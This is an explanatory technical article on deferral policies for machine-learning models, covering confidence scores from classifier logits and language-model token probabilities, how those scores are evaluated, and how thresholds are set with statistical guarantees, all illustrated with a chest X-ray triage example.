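# Deciding when an AI model should defer: confidence scores from final outputs and their limits

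## What a deferral policy decides and what it can read

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, for each input, whether to use a model's answer or set it aside. If the answer is set aside, the case may go to a person, a stronger model, or nobody. Such a rule is needed because machine learning models by default return an answer for every input, even when the answer is probably wrong.

A hospital might run a classifier on chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, with a deferral policy that either files the classifier's finding for each scan or sends the scan to a radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe this sort of triage as an intermediate step towards full automation, which many obstacles still limit even though neural networks can already outperform radiologists at the task. The policy only chooses which scans the radiologist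 reads, so its value depends on whether it picks the ones that the classifier gets wrong and the radiologist gets right.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a classifier can fail on a scan, ambiguity and novelty. A scan is ambiguous if the classifier has not captured how images like it relate to diagnoses, perhaps because healthy and diseased lungs look alike in such images or because the images lack the information needed for a diagnosis. A scan is novel if it differs too much from the training data, for example because a broken sensor produced it. A policy that catches failures caused by ambiguity may miss those caused by novelty.

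### Abstaining, handing over, calling a larger model

In selective prediction, the policy either returns the model's answer or withholds it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system as a classifier f paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system returns f(x) and 0 when it returns "don't know". The problem does not cover what happens after a "don't know". The designer tries to return as many answers as possible while keeping errors rare among them.

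The radiologist's queue differs because a particular person reads those scans, and that person makes mistakes too. Learning to defer means training a rule that takes these mistakes into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising melanoma without pigment. If the detector can only abstain when unsure, it passes those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the system does better when the detector answers despite its uncertainty and passes on more of the cases the doctor knows well.

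The expert (whoever receives the deferred cases) may also have information that the model lacks. Mozannar and Sontag mention data withheld from the model for privacy reasons. The policy then has to predict when that information would help without access to it. For training, Mozannar and Sontag assume only a sample of past cases with the expert's decisions.

A cascade puts a second model in the expert's place. A cheap model answers first, and the system calls a costlier one only for the deferred inputs, so the usual motive is to save computation. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, state the aim for two fixed models as a sum to minimise:

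- the share of all inputs on which the policy keeps the first model's answer and that answer is wrong, plus
- the share of all inputs on which the policy calls the second model and the second model is wrong.

The last part of the problem is a cap on how often the policy may call the second model. Without the cap, the best policy would call the second model every time, provided that model is never worse than the first.

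The three settings are closely related. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that their objective is a special case of the one in Mozannar and Sontag, with the larger model as the expert. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention when the expert's loss is the same on every case. In practice, the settings differ in how much the policy has to predict. An abstention policy only has to predict the model's own errors. In the other two settings, the policy also has to predict the expert's errors, which a score computed from the first model's outputs does not directly measure.

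The reject option is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. That work assumed known probability distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and studied what a classifier learned from a finite sample can achieve. They found that in their noise-free setting, when no error is tolerable, the best selection function rejects every input on which the hypotheses that fit the training data disagree. Thresholding a soft output, already the common heuristic, does not produce this function. Madras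 and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2017, and Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with a training loss that *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) lists as the first Bayes-consistent one for learning to defer. Minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over all possible functions yields the best possible classifier and the best possible deferral policy together.

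### From hidden state to confidence score

Most policies in use read very little of what the network computes. To see how little, follow one scan through the classifier.

Each layer of the network turns the scan into a vector of activations, the hidden state at that layer. The final layer holds one weight vector for each class and takes its dot product with the last hidden state. The results are the logits, one raw score per class. Suppose the classes are pneumonia, some other abnormality and a clear lung, and the logits come out as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

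exp(2.0) = 7.39, exp(1.0) = 2.72, exp(0.1) = 1.11, total 11.21

This gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the model predicts pneumonia. The most common confidence score, the maximum softmax probability, is 0.66 here. The policy compares this score with a threshold. The system files the finding if the threshold is 0.6 and sends the scan to the radiologist if it is 0.7.

A policy could read from any stage of this path, or even ignore the classifier and read only the scan. Hendrickx and colleagues call a policy that reads only the scan a separated rejector. They note that it suits novel inputs better than ambiguous ones, because a rule that never consults the classifier has trouble finding the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The hidden state gives the policy a long vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers. The logits and the probabilities each give it one number per class.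 The final score is a single number, so it loses some of the differences between sets of probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.66, 0.34 and 0.00 give the same score as 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, though the classifier has narrowed the choice to two findings only in the first case.

The input can matter as well as the model's score. Madras and colleagues compare a policy that reads only the model's output probability with one that also reads the input. The reason they give for preferring the second is that the expert's expected loss may vary across inputs differently from the model's. A threshold on the score gives the same decision for two scans that both score 0.66. The decisions should differ if one scan shows a condition that the radiologist reads well and the other shows a condition that the radiologist often misses.

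Most deferral policies use only the model's output, largely because doing so is convenient. A threshold on a score needs no retraining and works with any classifier that returns probabilities, whereas only whoever runs the network can read its hidden states. Hendrickx and colleagues judge that a confidence measure built on properties of the model itself would likely work better than one built on its output probabilities, but would be specific to one type of model. They see output probabilities as a compromise and explain their popularity that way. This is a judgement from a survey, not an experimental result.

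There is also some reason to hope that the output retains the useful information in the hidden state. Geifman and El-Yaniv averaged the activations of the 128 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, once over images that it correctly labelled "8" and once over images that it wrongly labelled "8". The active neurons responded much more strongly to the correctly labelled images, and the difference was spread over many neurons, so the hidden state contained a sign of correctness. Geifman and El-Yaniv expected this sign to carry through to the softmax, and offered this as an intuition for why the softmax score works, since they knew of no rigorous explanation. Because they averaged the activations over many images, the result doesn't show how much of the sign survives for a single image.

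### Measuring a policy

A deferral policy can be measured by its coverage and selective accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers itself, or one minus the deferral rate. Selective accuracy is the model's accuracy on those inputs. Much of the literature instead uses selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy when answers are scored as right or wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if answers with higher scores are more often correct, raises selective accuracy.

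The designer has to fix either risk or coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions: fix the highest tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a network that was right on 93.54% of validation images. They set a maximum error rate of 1%, with a guarantee that holds with probability 99.9% for data from the same distribution. The resulting threshold kept 78.56% of the test images and excluded most of the errors, leaving an error rate of 0.92% on the images it kept.

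A small example shows how the measures behave. A model makes ten predictions, and its third and ninth most confident are wrong. The table gives the selective accuracy at four levels of coverage, then what a perfect ordering would achieve by ranking both errors last. The last two columns give the whole system's accuracy with an expert who is always right, and its expected accuracy with an expert who has an 80% chance of being right on any case.

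| Coverage | Errors kept | Selective accuracy | With perfect ordering | System, perfect expert | System, 80% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 of 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 87.5% | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 0 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |

Deferring the two least confident predictions removes one error and raises selective accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. Deferring three more removes only correct answers, so selective accuracy falls back to 80%, which is what deferring half of the cases at random would give on average. The remaining error, at rank 3, has such high confidence that it stays in the accepted set until the policy has deferred nearly everything.

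The perfect-ordering column follows a bound that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use as a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. If the classifier's overall accuracy is *a*, the best possible selective accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to *a*, and *a* divided by the coverage above that. The real score falls short of this bound by 12.5 percentage points at 80% coverage and 20 points at 50%.

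The deferral curve plots system accuracy against the share of inputs deferred. (Jitkrittum and colleagues plot error instead, so lower curves are better in their plots.) The last two columns of the table give points on two such curves, which differ even though the model, the score and the ranking are the same. Going from 20% to 50% deferral lowers accuracy by six points with the fallible expert. With the perfect expert, accuracy doesn't change, but the extra deferrals take up more of the expert's time. A curve of selective accuracy against coverage can't show this difference because it leaves out the deferred cases.

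AUROC summarizes the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has eight correct answers and two wrong ones, which form 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Two correct answers rank above the error at rank 3, and seven rank above the error at rank 9, so the correct answer ranks higher in 9 of the 16 pairs. The AUROC is therefore about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

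A single number for a whole ranking doesn't show where the errors are. If the two errors move to ranks 5 and 7, the AUROC is still 9/16, but selective accuracy rises from 75% to 100% at 40% coverage and drops from 87.5% to 75% at 80% coverage. A hospital with enough radiologists to read most of its scans should prefer the new ranking, and one with few radiologists should prefer the original. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that a higher AUROC does not always come with a larger area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage. That area is itself a flawed measure, because it favours models that were already accurate before any deferral.

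A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so about 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Deferral needs a different property, which is that confidence separates correct predictions from errors. A classifier that is right on 80% of scans and gives every scan a confidence of exactly 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. Yet a threshold at or below 0.8 keeps every scan, a higher one defers every scan, and the AUROC is 0.5 if ties count as half. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, a study of deferral on retinal images, describes the general problem as a gap between a property that holds on average and one that has to hold case by case.

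An overconfident classifier can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If the eight correct answers in the earlier example had a confidence of 0.99 and the two wrong ones 0.98, the classifier would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.985 would separate the two groups perfectly. When a policy sets its threshold by looking at results on labelled data, only the order of the scores matters. Their absolute values matter when the policy compares them with an outside figure, such as the radiologist's own accuracy.

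All of these measures apply equally to a score taken from the softmax and to one computed from a hidden state, so the two can be compared empirically. If the softmax score retains everything relevant to the deferral decision, a policy with access to the hidden state cannot rank the same inputs any better, and its deferral curve will be no higher. If that policy does rank them better, the hidden state contained relevant information that the softmax score lost.

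## How a single prediction gets a confidence score

Several methods turn a classifier's logits into a confidence score, and they don't always rank inputs in the same order. Five common scores need only the logits from a single forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input. Other methods run the network several times, train extra networks, or adjust a score with held-out data (labelled examples not used in training).

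### Five scores from the same logits

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives a scan logits of 4 for pneumonia, 2 for some other abnormality and 1 for a clear lung. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71, so the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The table shows five scores for this scan, where z is a logit and p is a probability. The last column shows the scores recalculated with 5 added to every logit.

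| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 9, 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest p | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Margin | largest p − second-largest p | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.52 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Maximum logit | largest z | 4 | 9 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z) | −4.17 | −9.17 |

Lower entropy and lower energy mean more confidence, so a policy that keeps high scores uses their negatives.

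The case for using the maximum softmax probability is mostly empirical. Correct predictions tend to have higher values than wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this on several tasks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. The score was much less reliable as a probability of being correct. Wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 86%, 80%, and 66% on the three datasets, and the digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the probabilities. For example, raising the pneumonia logit from 4 to 5 raises its probability from 0.844 to 0.936.

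The margin is the difference in probability between the predicted class and the second most likely class. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K (about 1.10 for three classes) when K classes share it equally.

Margin and entropy can rank predictions in opposite orders. In the earlier pair of scans, the first had probabilities of 0.66, 0.34 and 0.00, and the second had 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. A policy based on margin would defer the first scan sooner because its margin is smaller (0.32 against 0.49), while a policy based on entropy would defer the second sooner because its entropy is higher (0.88 against 0.64). Which order is better depends on whether this classifier errs more often when it has one strong rival class or several weak ones.

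The margin can also rank two inputs in the opposite order from the maximum softmax probability. In an example from Kuboyama's *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), one image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first has the higher maximum, but the second has the larger margin, 0.32 against 0.21. With only two classes, all three scores rank inputs identically because the larger probability determines the smaller one.

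Even with more classes, the practical difference between entropy and the maximum softmax probability can be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence between the softmax probabilities and a uniform distribution. This equals ln K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. Its AUROCs were highly correlated with those of the maximum softmax probability.

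Maximum logit and energy are computed from the logits without the softmax. The maximum logit is the raw score of the predicted class, used as a measure of the evidence for that class. Energy combines the evidence for all the classes. The negative energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is a smoothed maximum. With K classes, it lies between the largest logit and ln K above it. Here it is 4.17, and the largest logit is 4.

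### What the softmax discards

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by about 148. The softmax divides each exponential by their sum, which grows by the same factor, so the probabilities and any score computed from them stay the same. The maximum logit and the negative energy, which are computed directly from the logits, both rise by 5.

A short identity connects the three quantities. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is the maximum logit minus the negative energy:

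- for logits 4, 2, 1: ln 0.844 = 4 − 4.17 = −0.17
- for logits 9, 7, 6: ln 0.844 = 9 − 9.17 = −0.17

The softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their common level. You can recover the differences from the probabilities. For example, ln(0.844/0.114) gives the gap of 2 between the top two logits. But logits of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as logits of 9, 7 and 6, so a policy can't use maximum logit or energy if the service it depends on returns only probabilities.

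The common level may not be useful. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not directly reward any particular level. The level could still help identify novel inputs if, for instance, the network produces low logits for every class when an image is unlike anything in its training data. But it can mislead on ambiguous inputs. A scan with logits of 9, 8.5 and 8 has a maximum logit more than twice that of the first scan, yet its maximum softmax probability is only 0.51.

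### The scores compared on the same models

Recent comparisons suggest that energy often ranks right and wrong answers less accurately than the maximum softmax probability does. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes energy as more informative because it uses the full logit vector, but more information about the logits doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) computed several scores on the same predictions. The table shows results for CLIP, which matches images with text; EVA, an image classifier trained on labelled images; and DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The logit margin in the last row is the gap between the two largest logits, which is 2 for both sets of logits in the worked example. The measure is selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, rescaled so that 0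 means a perfect ranking and 1 means deferring at random.

| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | EVA, ImageNet | DistilBERT, Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.542 | 0.256 | 0.368 |
| Maximum logit | 0.542 | 0.371 | 0.384 |
| Energy | 0.901 | 0.590 | 0.397 |
| Logit margin | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0.376 |

(For CLIP, the first row is a close variant of the maximum softmax probability adapted to that kind of model.)

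The choice of score mattered a lot for the image models. With CLIP, energy was barely better than deferring at random, while the logit margin closed about three quarters of the gap between random deferral and a perfect ranking. On the reviews, the four scores were nearly tied, with the maximum softmax probability slightly ahead. No score was best with all three models, though energy always came last.

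This is probably because energy and maximum logit come from research on detecting novel inputs, not ambiguous ones. The logit margin measures only how close the decision was, regardless of the overall level of the logits, which better matches what a deferral policy needs on ordinary data.

Energy did worse than the maximum softmax probability on unfamiliar images in tests by Shin and Kim (2026). *A Canary in the Neural Mine* averaged results over 77 test conditions made up of corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and images chosen to be difficult. With a vision transformer, the AUROC was 0.854 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.802 for the maximum logit and 0.774 for energy. With another network, EfficientNet-B4, the figures were 0.832, 0.785 and 0.675. Scores that use more of the softmax probabilities didn't beat the maximum either. On the vision transformer, Doctor, which is closely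 related to a form of entropy, reached 0.851, and GEN reached 0.799.

Since the best score varies, a designer might test several on the deployed model's own data, but this can take many labels. Kuboyama compared maximum softmax probability, entropy and margin for ten image classifiers, each with 10,000 test images, to find the score with the smallest share of accepted errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. Each score was best for at least one classifier. Kuboyama revealed labels one at a time and stopped once the remaining labels could no longer change the result, which took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best still took between 50% and 67%. A designer who accepts a statistical estimate, rather than certainty about the best score on a fixed set of images, would need fewer labels. Still, the scores often rank inputs so similarly that finding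 the better one takes many labels.

### Temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles

A designer can also keep the trained classifier and try to improve its uncertainty estimate. Temperature scaling still needs only one forward pass per input. Monte Carlo dropout needs several passes through one network, and a deep ensemble needs one pass through each of several networks.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Heng and Soh trace it to work by Guo and colleagues in 2017, which found that modern neural classifiers tend to be poorly calibrated. To choose T, the designer runs the classifier on held-out data, stores the logits, and searches for the value that gives the true labels the highest total log-probability. This doesn't change the network's weights.

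With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The predicted class is still pneumonia, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. Suppose 100 held-out scans all had the original logits, and 63 of them showed pneumonia, 23 another abnormality and 14 a clear lung. The original confidence of 0.844 would be too high, and the search would give a T of about 2. A real dataset has many different sets of logits, so one T can only fit them on average. Temperature scaling mainly changes what the confidence numbers mean, and, as Rabanser and Papernot argue, it rarely changes the order in which a policy defers inputs.

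**Monte Carlo dropout** builds on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Designers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times, and measures how much the output changes.

Geifman and El-Yaniv apply dropout in the last fully connected layer and record the output for the most probable class on each pass. They use the variance of these outputs as the uncertainty estimate and its negative as the confidence score. Suppose five passes give one scan pneumonia probabilities of 0.84, 0.80, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.85, and give another scan 0.99, 0.60, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.96. Both average 0.84, but the variance is about 0.0007 for the first scan and 0.025 for the second, so a policy that used the variance would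 defer the second scan first.

Scores that use the extra passes sometimes rank errors no better than a single softmax output, and sometimes worse. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests, dropout variance and maximum softmax probability gave almost identical curves of risk against coverage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, maximum softmax probability was clearly better. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout variance. These results date from 2017 and cover one way of applying dropout, so they don't rule out better versions.

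**Deep ensembles** use several networks instead of randomly changing one. The designer trains copies of the classifier from different random starting weights, so their final weights differ somewhat. At test time, the system averages the copies' probabilities for each input. If three copies give a scan pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the average is 0.68. The first copy alone would have given 0.95, with no sign of disagreement. The policy can apply a threshold to the largest averaged probability or use the amount of disagreement as a separate score.

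An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, so it is poorly suited to someone who has one finished model and cannot train more. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes combining predictions from checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved at different points during one training run. This avoids the extra training runs, but it works only if the checkpoints were kept, and each checkpoint still needs its own forward pass.

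### Setting the threshold

A policy needs a threshold for whichever score it uses. The simplest method is to compute the score for every held-out example and sort the results. If the hospital's radiologists can read 20% of scans, the threshold goes just above the lowest 20% of the held-out scores. This method doesn't need labels, because it controls only how many scans the policy defers.

Controlling the error rate requires labels. The designer can lower the threshold step by step, count the errors among the accepted examples, and stop before the error rate passes the target. But because the sample is finite, a designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most favourable one will tend to pick one that performs better on the held-out data than it will on new data. Rabanser and Papernot give the random error in the estimated threshold and selective accuracy as on the order of 1/√n for n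 held-out examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, called selection with guaranteed risk, builds in a margin for this luck. The designer chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The method then works as follows:

1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, e.
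3. Find an upper bound b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which e or fewer errors among n answers would occur with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the method will try. In symbols, b solves Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, with j running from 0 to e.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat until k thresholds have had their turn, halving the range of the search each time.

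Each step halves the range, so k is only about the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples, or 13 for 5,000 examples. Dividing δ by k ensures that the bounds for all the thresholds hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee remains valid after searching among them.

The margin for luck can be large. Suppose δ is 0.001, k is 13, and the policy makes no errors on the 1,000 held-out examples it accepts. The equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001/13, which gives b = 0.0094. The error rate is therefore only guaranteed to be below about 0.94%, even though the policy made no errors on those examples.

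Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment shows why the margin is needed. The threshold for the 1% target had an error rate of 0.79% on the roughly 5,000 images used to choose it, so the rate could rise to 0.92% on the test images and still meet the target. The policy kept 84.66% of the test images with a 2% target and 95.96% with a 5% target. The guarantee holds for any score, but if the score separates errors from correct answers poorly, the policy has to reject more inputs to meet the target. If errors are mixed with correct answers even at the highest scores, the policy may have to reject nearly everything to reach a low error rate, or no threshold may reach it.

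Conformal prediction also uses held-out data to choose a cutoff, but it returns a set of classes instead of a single answer. In a common version, the designer computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class for each held-out example. With 99 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the designer takes the 90th smallest of these values, called q. In general, q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n examples and a miss rate of α. For a new input, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

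If q is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.1, and the set for the scan with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 contains pneumonia and the other abnormality. A policy that answers only when the set has exactly one class sends this scan to the radiologist. If q is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, the set contains only pneumonia, and the system files the finding. When at least one class reaches the cutoff, this policy is equivalent to a threshold on the second-largest probability. The conformal step sets that threshold but adds no new evidence about the scan.

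Conformal prediction guarantees that the set will contain the true class at least 90% of the time, on average over random draws of the held-out data and the new input. Conformal researchers call this share "coverage", which is different from the share of inputs that the model answers. The guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the answers that the policy keeps. Suppose that 50 out of 100 scans get single-class sets, and that 10 of the 100 sets miss the true class. If all 10 misses are among the single-class sets, the system files 50 findings and 20% of them are wrong.

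*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a separate selection step with its own coverage target. It tests maximum softmax probability, margin, entropy and energy as scores for that step, all computed from the logits. Conformal methods can attach a guarantee to such scores, but the quality of the ranking still depends on the score the designer supplies.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee covers only the average error rate across all accepted answers. The 99.9% in their experiments is the probability that the held-out sample led to a threshold that meets the target error rate, not the probability that a particular answer is right. Suppose the hospital's policy accepts 10,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, which meets a target of 1%. If 200 of the accepted scans came from a portable X-ray machine, all 100 errors could be among them. The policy would then be wrong on half the portable scans it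 accepts while still meeting the guarantee.

Both guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Suppose the hospital starts using the portable machine more, and the machine's share of accepted scans rises from 2% to 20%. The error rate among accepted scans then rises from 1% to 10%, even though the classifier, the score, the threshold and the error rate on each machine are unchanged. To restore the guarantee, the hospital would have to label a sample of the new mix of scans and set the threshold again.

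## How a generated text gets a confidence score

A classifier produces one set of probabilities for each input, while a language model produces one for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A twelve-token answer comes with twelve softmax distributions over the whole vocabulary, and none of them gives the probability that the answer is right.

The probability that a model writes a particular string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This can be low even when the model nearly always gives the same answer, because it can word the answer in many ways. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "It is Canberra" with 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.1 and "Sydney" with 0.2. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.4, but the model answers Canberra with probability 0.8. Longer strings also tend to have lower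 probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the product by another number below 1.

### One score from many token probabilities

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to reduce the token probabilities to one score. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to token i of an n-token answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

- The summed log-probability is Σ ln pᵢ, the logarithm of the product.
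- The length-normalised log-probability is (1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, the logarithm of the geometric mean. Perplexity is the exponential of its negative, so it gives the same ranking in reverse.
- The token quantile is the α-quantile of the values ln p₁ to ln pₙ. With α = 0 it is the value for the least certain token, and with α = 0.5 it is the median.

The table applies them to three answers. It shows probabilities instead of logarithms, which doesn't change the order.

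| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest token | 0.4 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99, one name at 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The product is higher for the five-token answer than for the 20-token answer, even though each token in the longer answer has a higher probability, 0.95. Because of this length bias, a policy with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the short answer and defer the long one purely because it is longer.

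Taking the geometric mean removes that effect but hides single uncertain tokens. The answer with the doubtful name has a geometric mean of 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 of the five-token answer, so the policy would defer the five-token answer first. If the question was "Who wrote this?", the name, which the model gave a probability of 0.2, is the only token that matters, because the other 19 are grammar and filler.

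The lowest token probability is low because of the name. But a longer answer is more likely to contain an improbable token, which may only reflect a choice between synonyms. The name does not affect the 0.4 quantile, which ranks the answer with that name highest. The four scores rank the three answers in four different orders.

### Which score worked best on FLAN-T5

Gupta and colleagues tested the scores on FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In their main cascade, the Base model answered first and the Large model answered the deferred inputs. They retrained neither model. Each prompt contained two or three worked examples, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

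Their main results cover 17 datasets: eight for classification or multiple choice, four for question answering, two for reading comprehension and three for translation. They scored translations with BLEURT, a learned metric, and the other tasks by accuracy. They summarised each policy by the area under its deferral curve, which is the system's average quality over all deferral rates. Deferring at random gives an area midway between the two models' scores.

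The French-to-English translations show length bias. Using the summed log-probability deferred mainly long outputs, while using the average overcorrected and deferred mainly short ones. Deferring long outputs was partly right, since many of the longest translations kept repeating one phrase. Even an ideal policy, based on which model's translation was better, deferred long outputs more often, though less so than the sum did. The lowest token probability flagged repetitions and unknown characters. The 0.8 quantile flagged short, uncertain outputs, because the model's token probabilities tended to rise as a translation went on.

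The table gives the area under the deferral curve for nine of the datasets. The random column is calculated from the percentage gains that Gupta and colleagues report. The last two columns are for trained rules.

| Dataset | Random | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Trained on quantiles | Trained, with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.854 |
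| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.722 |
| ANLI-R1 (a harder version of MNLI) | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.519 | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.563 |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
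| TyDiQA, Indonesian | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.235 | 0.242 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.166 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| German to French | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
| French to English | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.614 | 0.619 | 0.618 |

BoolQ answers are a single token, so all five fixed scores are the same number. With longer answers, the choice of score matters, and no fixed score is reliable. The sum is the best of the five on the Indonesian and Swahili questions but worse than random on MNLI and TriviaQA. MNLI is a classification task, but its labels are strings with different numbers of tokens, so length can distort the ranking there too. A score can do worse than random in a cascade because deferral helps only where the large model is right and the small one is wrong. Many of the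 trivia questions with the lowest scores may have been too hard for both models.

### Training a rule on the token probabilities

Since the best quantile varied, Gupta and colleagues trained a post-hoc deferral rule to combine them:

1. For each answer, compute 22 numbers: the sum, the average and 20 quantiles. An answer of any length then gives the rule the same number of inputs.
2. Label each training example 1 if the large model is right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, use the difference between the two BLEURT scores.
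3. Train a five-layer network to predict the label from the 22 numbers, and defer the inputs with the highest predictions.

The network did poorly on many datasets when Gupta and colleagues replaced the quantiles with the raw list of token probabilities, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The seventh token of one answer has no particular relation to the seventh token of another, so the network had trouble learning from a probability's position in the list.

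The trained rule beat all five fixed scores on seven of the 17 datasets, tied with the best of them on three and did worse than the best on seven. This is a demanding comparison, because the best fixed score changes from dataset to dataset and a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The trained rule was never more than 0.3% worse than random deferral, whereas the sum was 13% worse on TriviaQA. Its clearest losses were on the Indonesian and Swahili questions, where it had fewer than 4,000 labelled examples to learn from, compared with about 10,000 for most other datasets. Those two test sets had only about 500 questions each, so the losses are uncertain.

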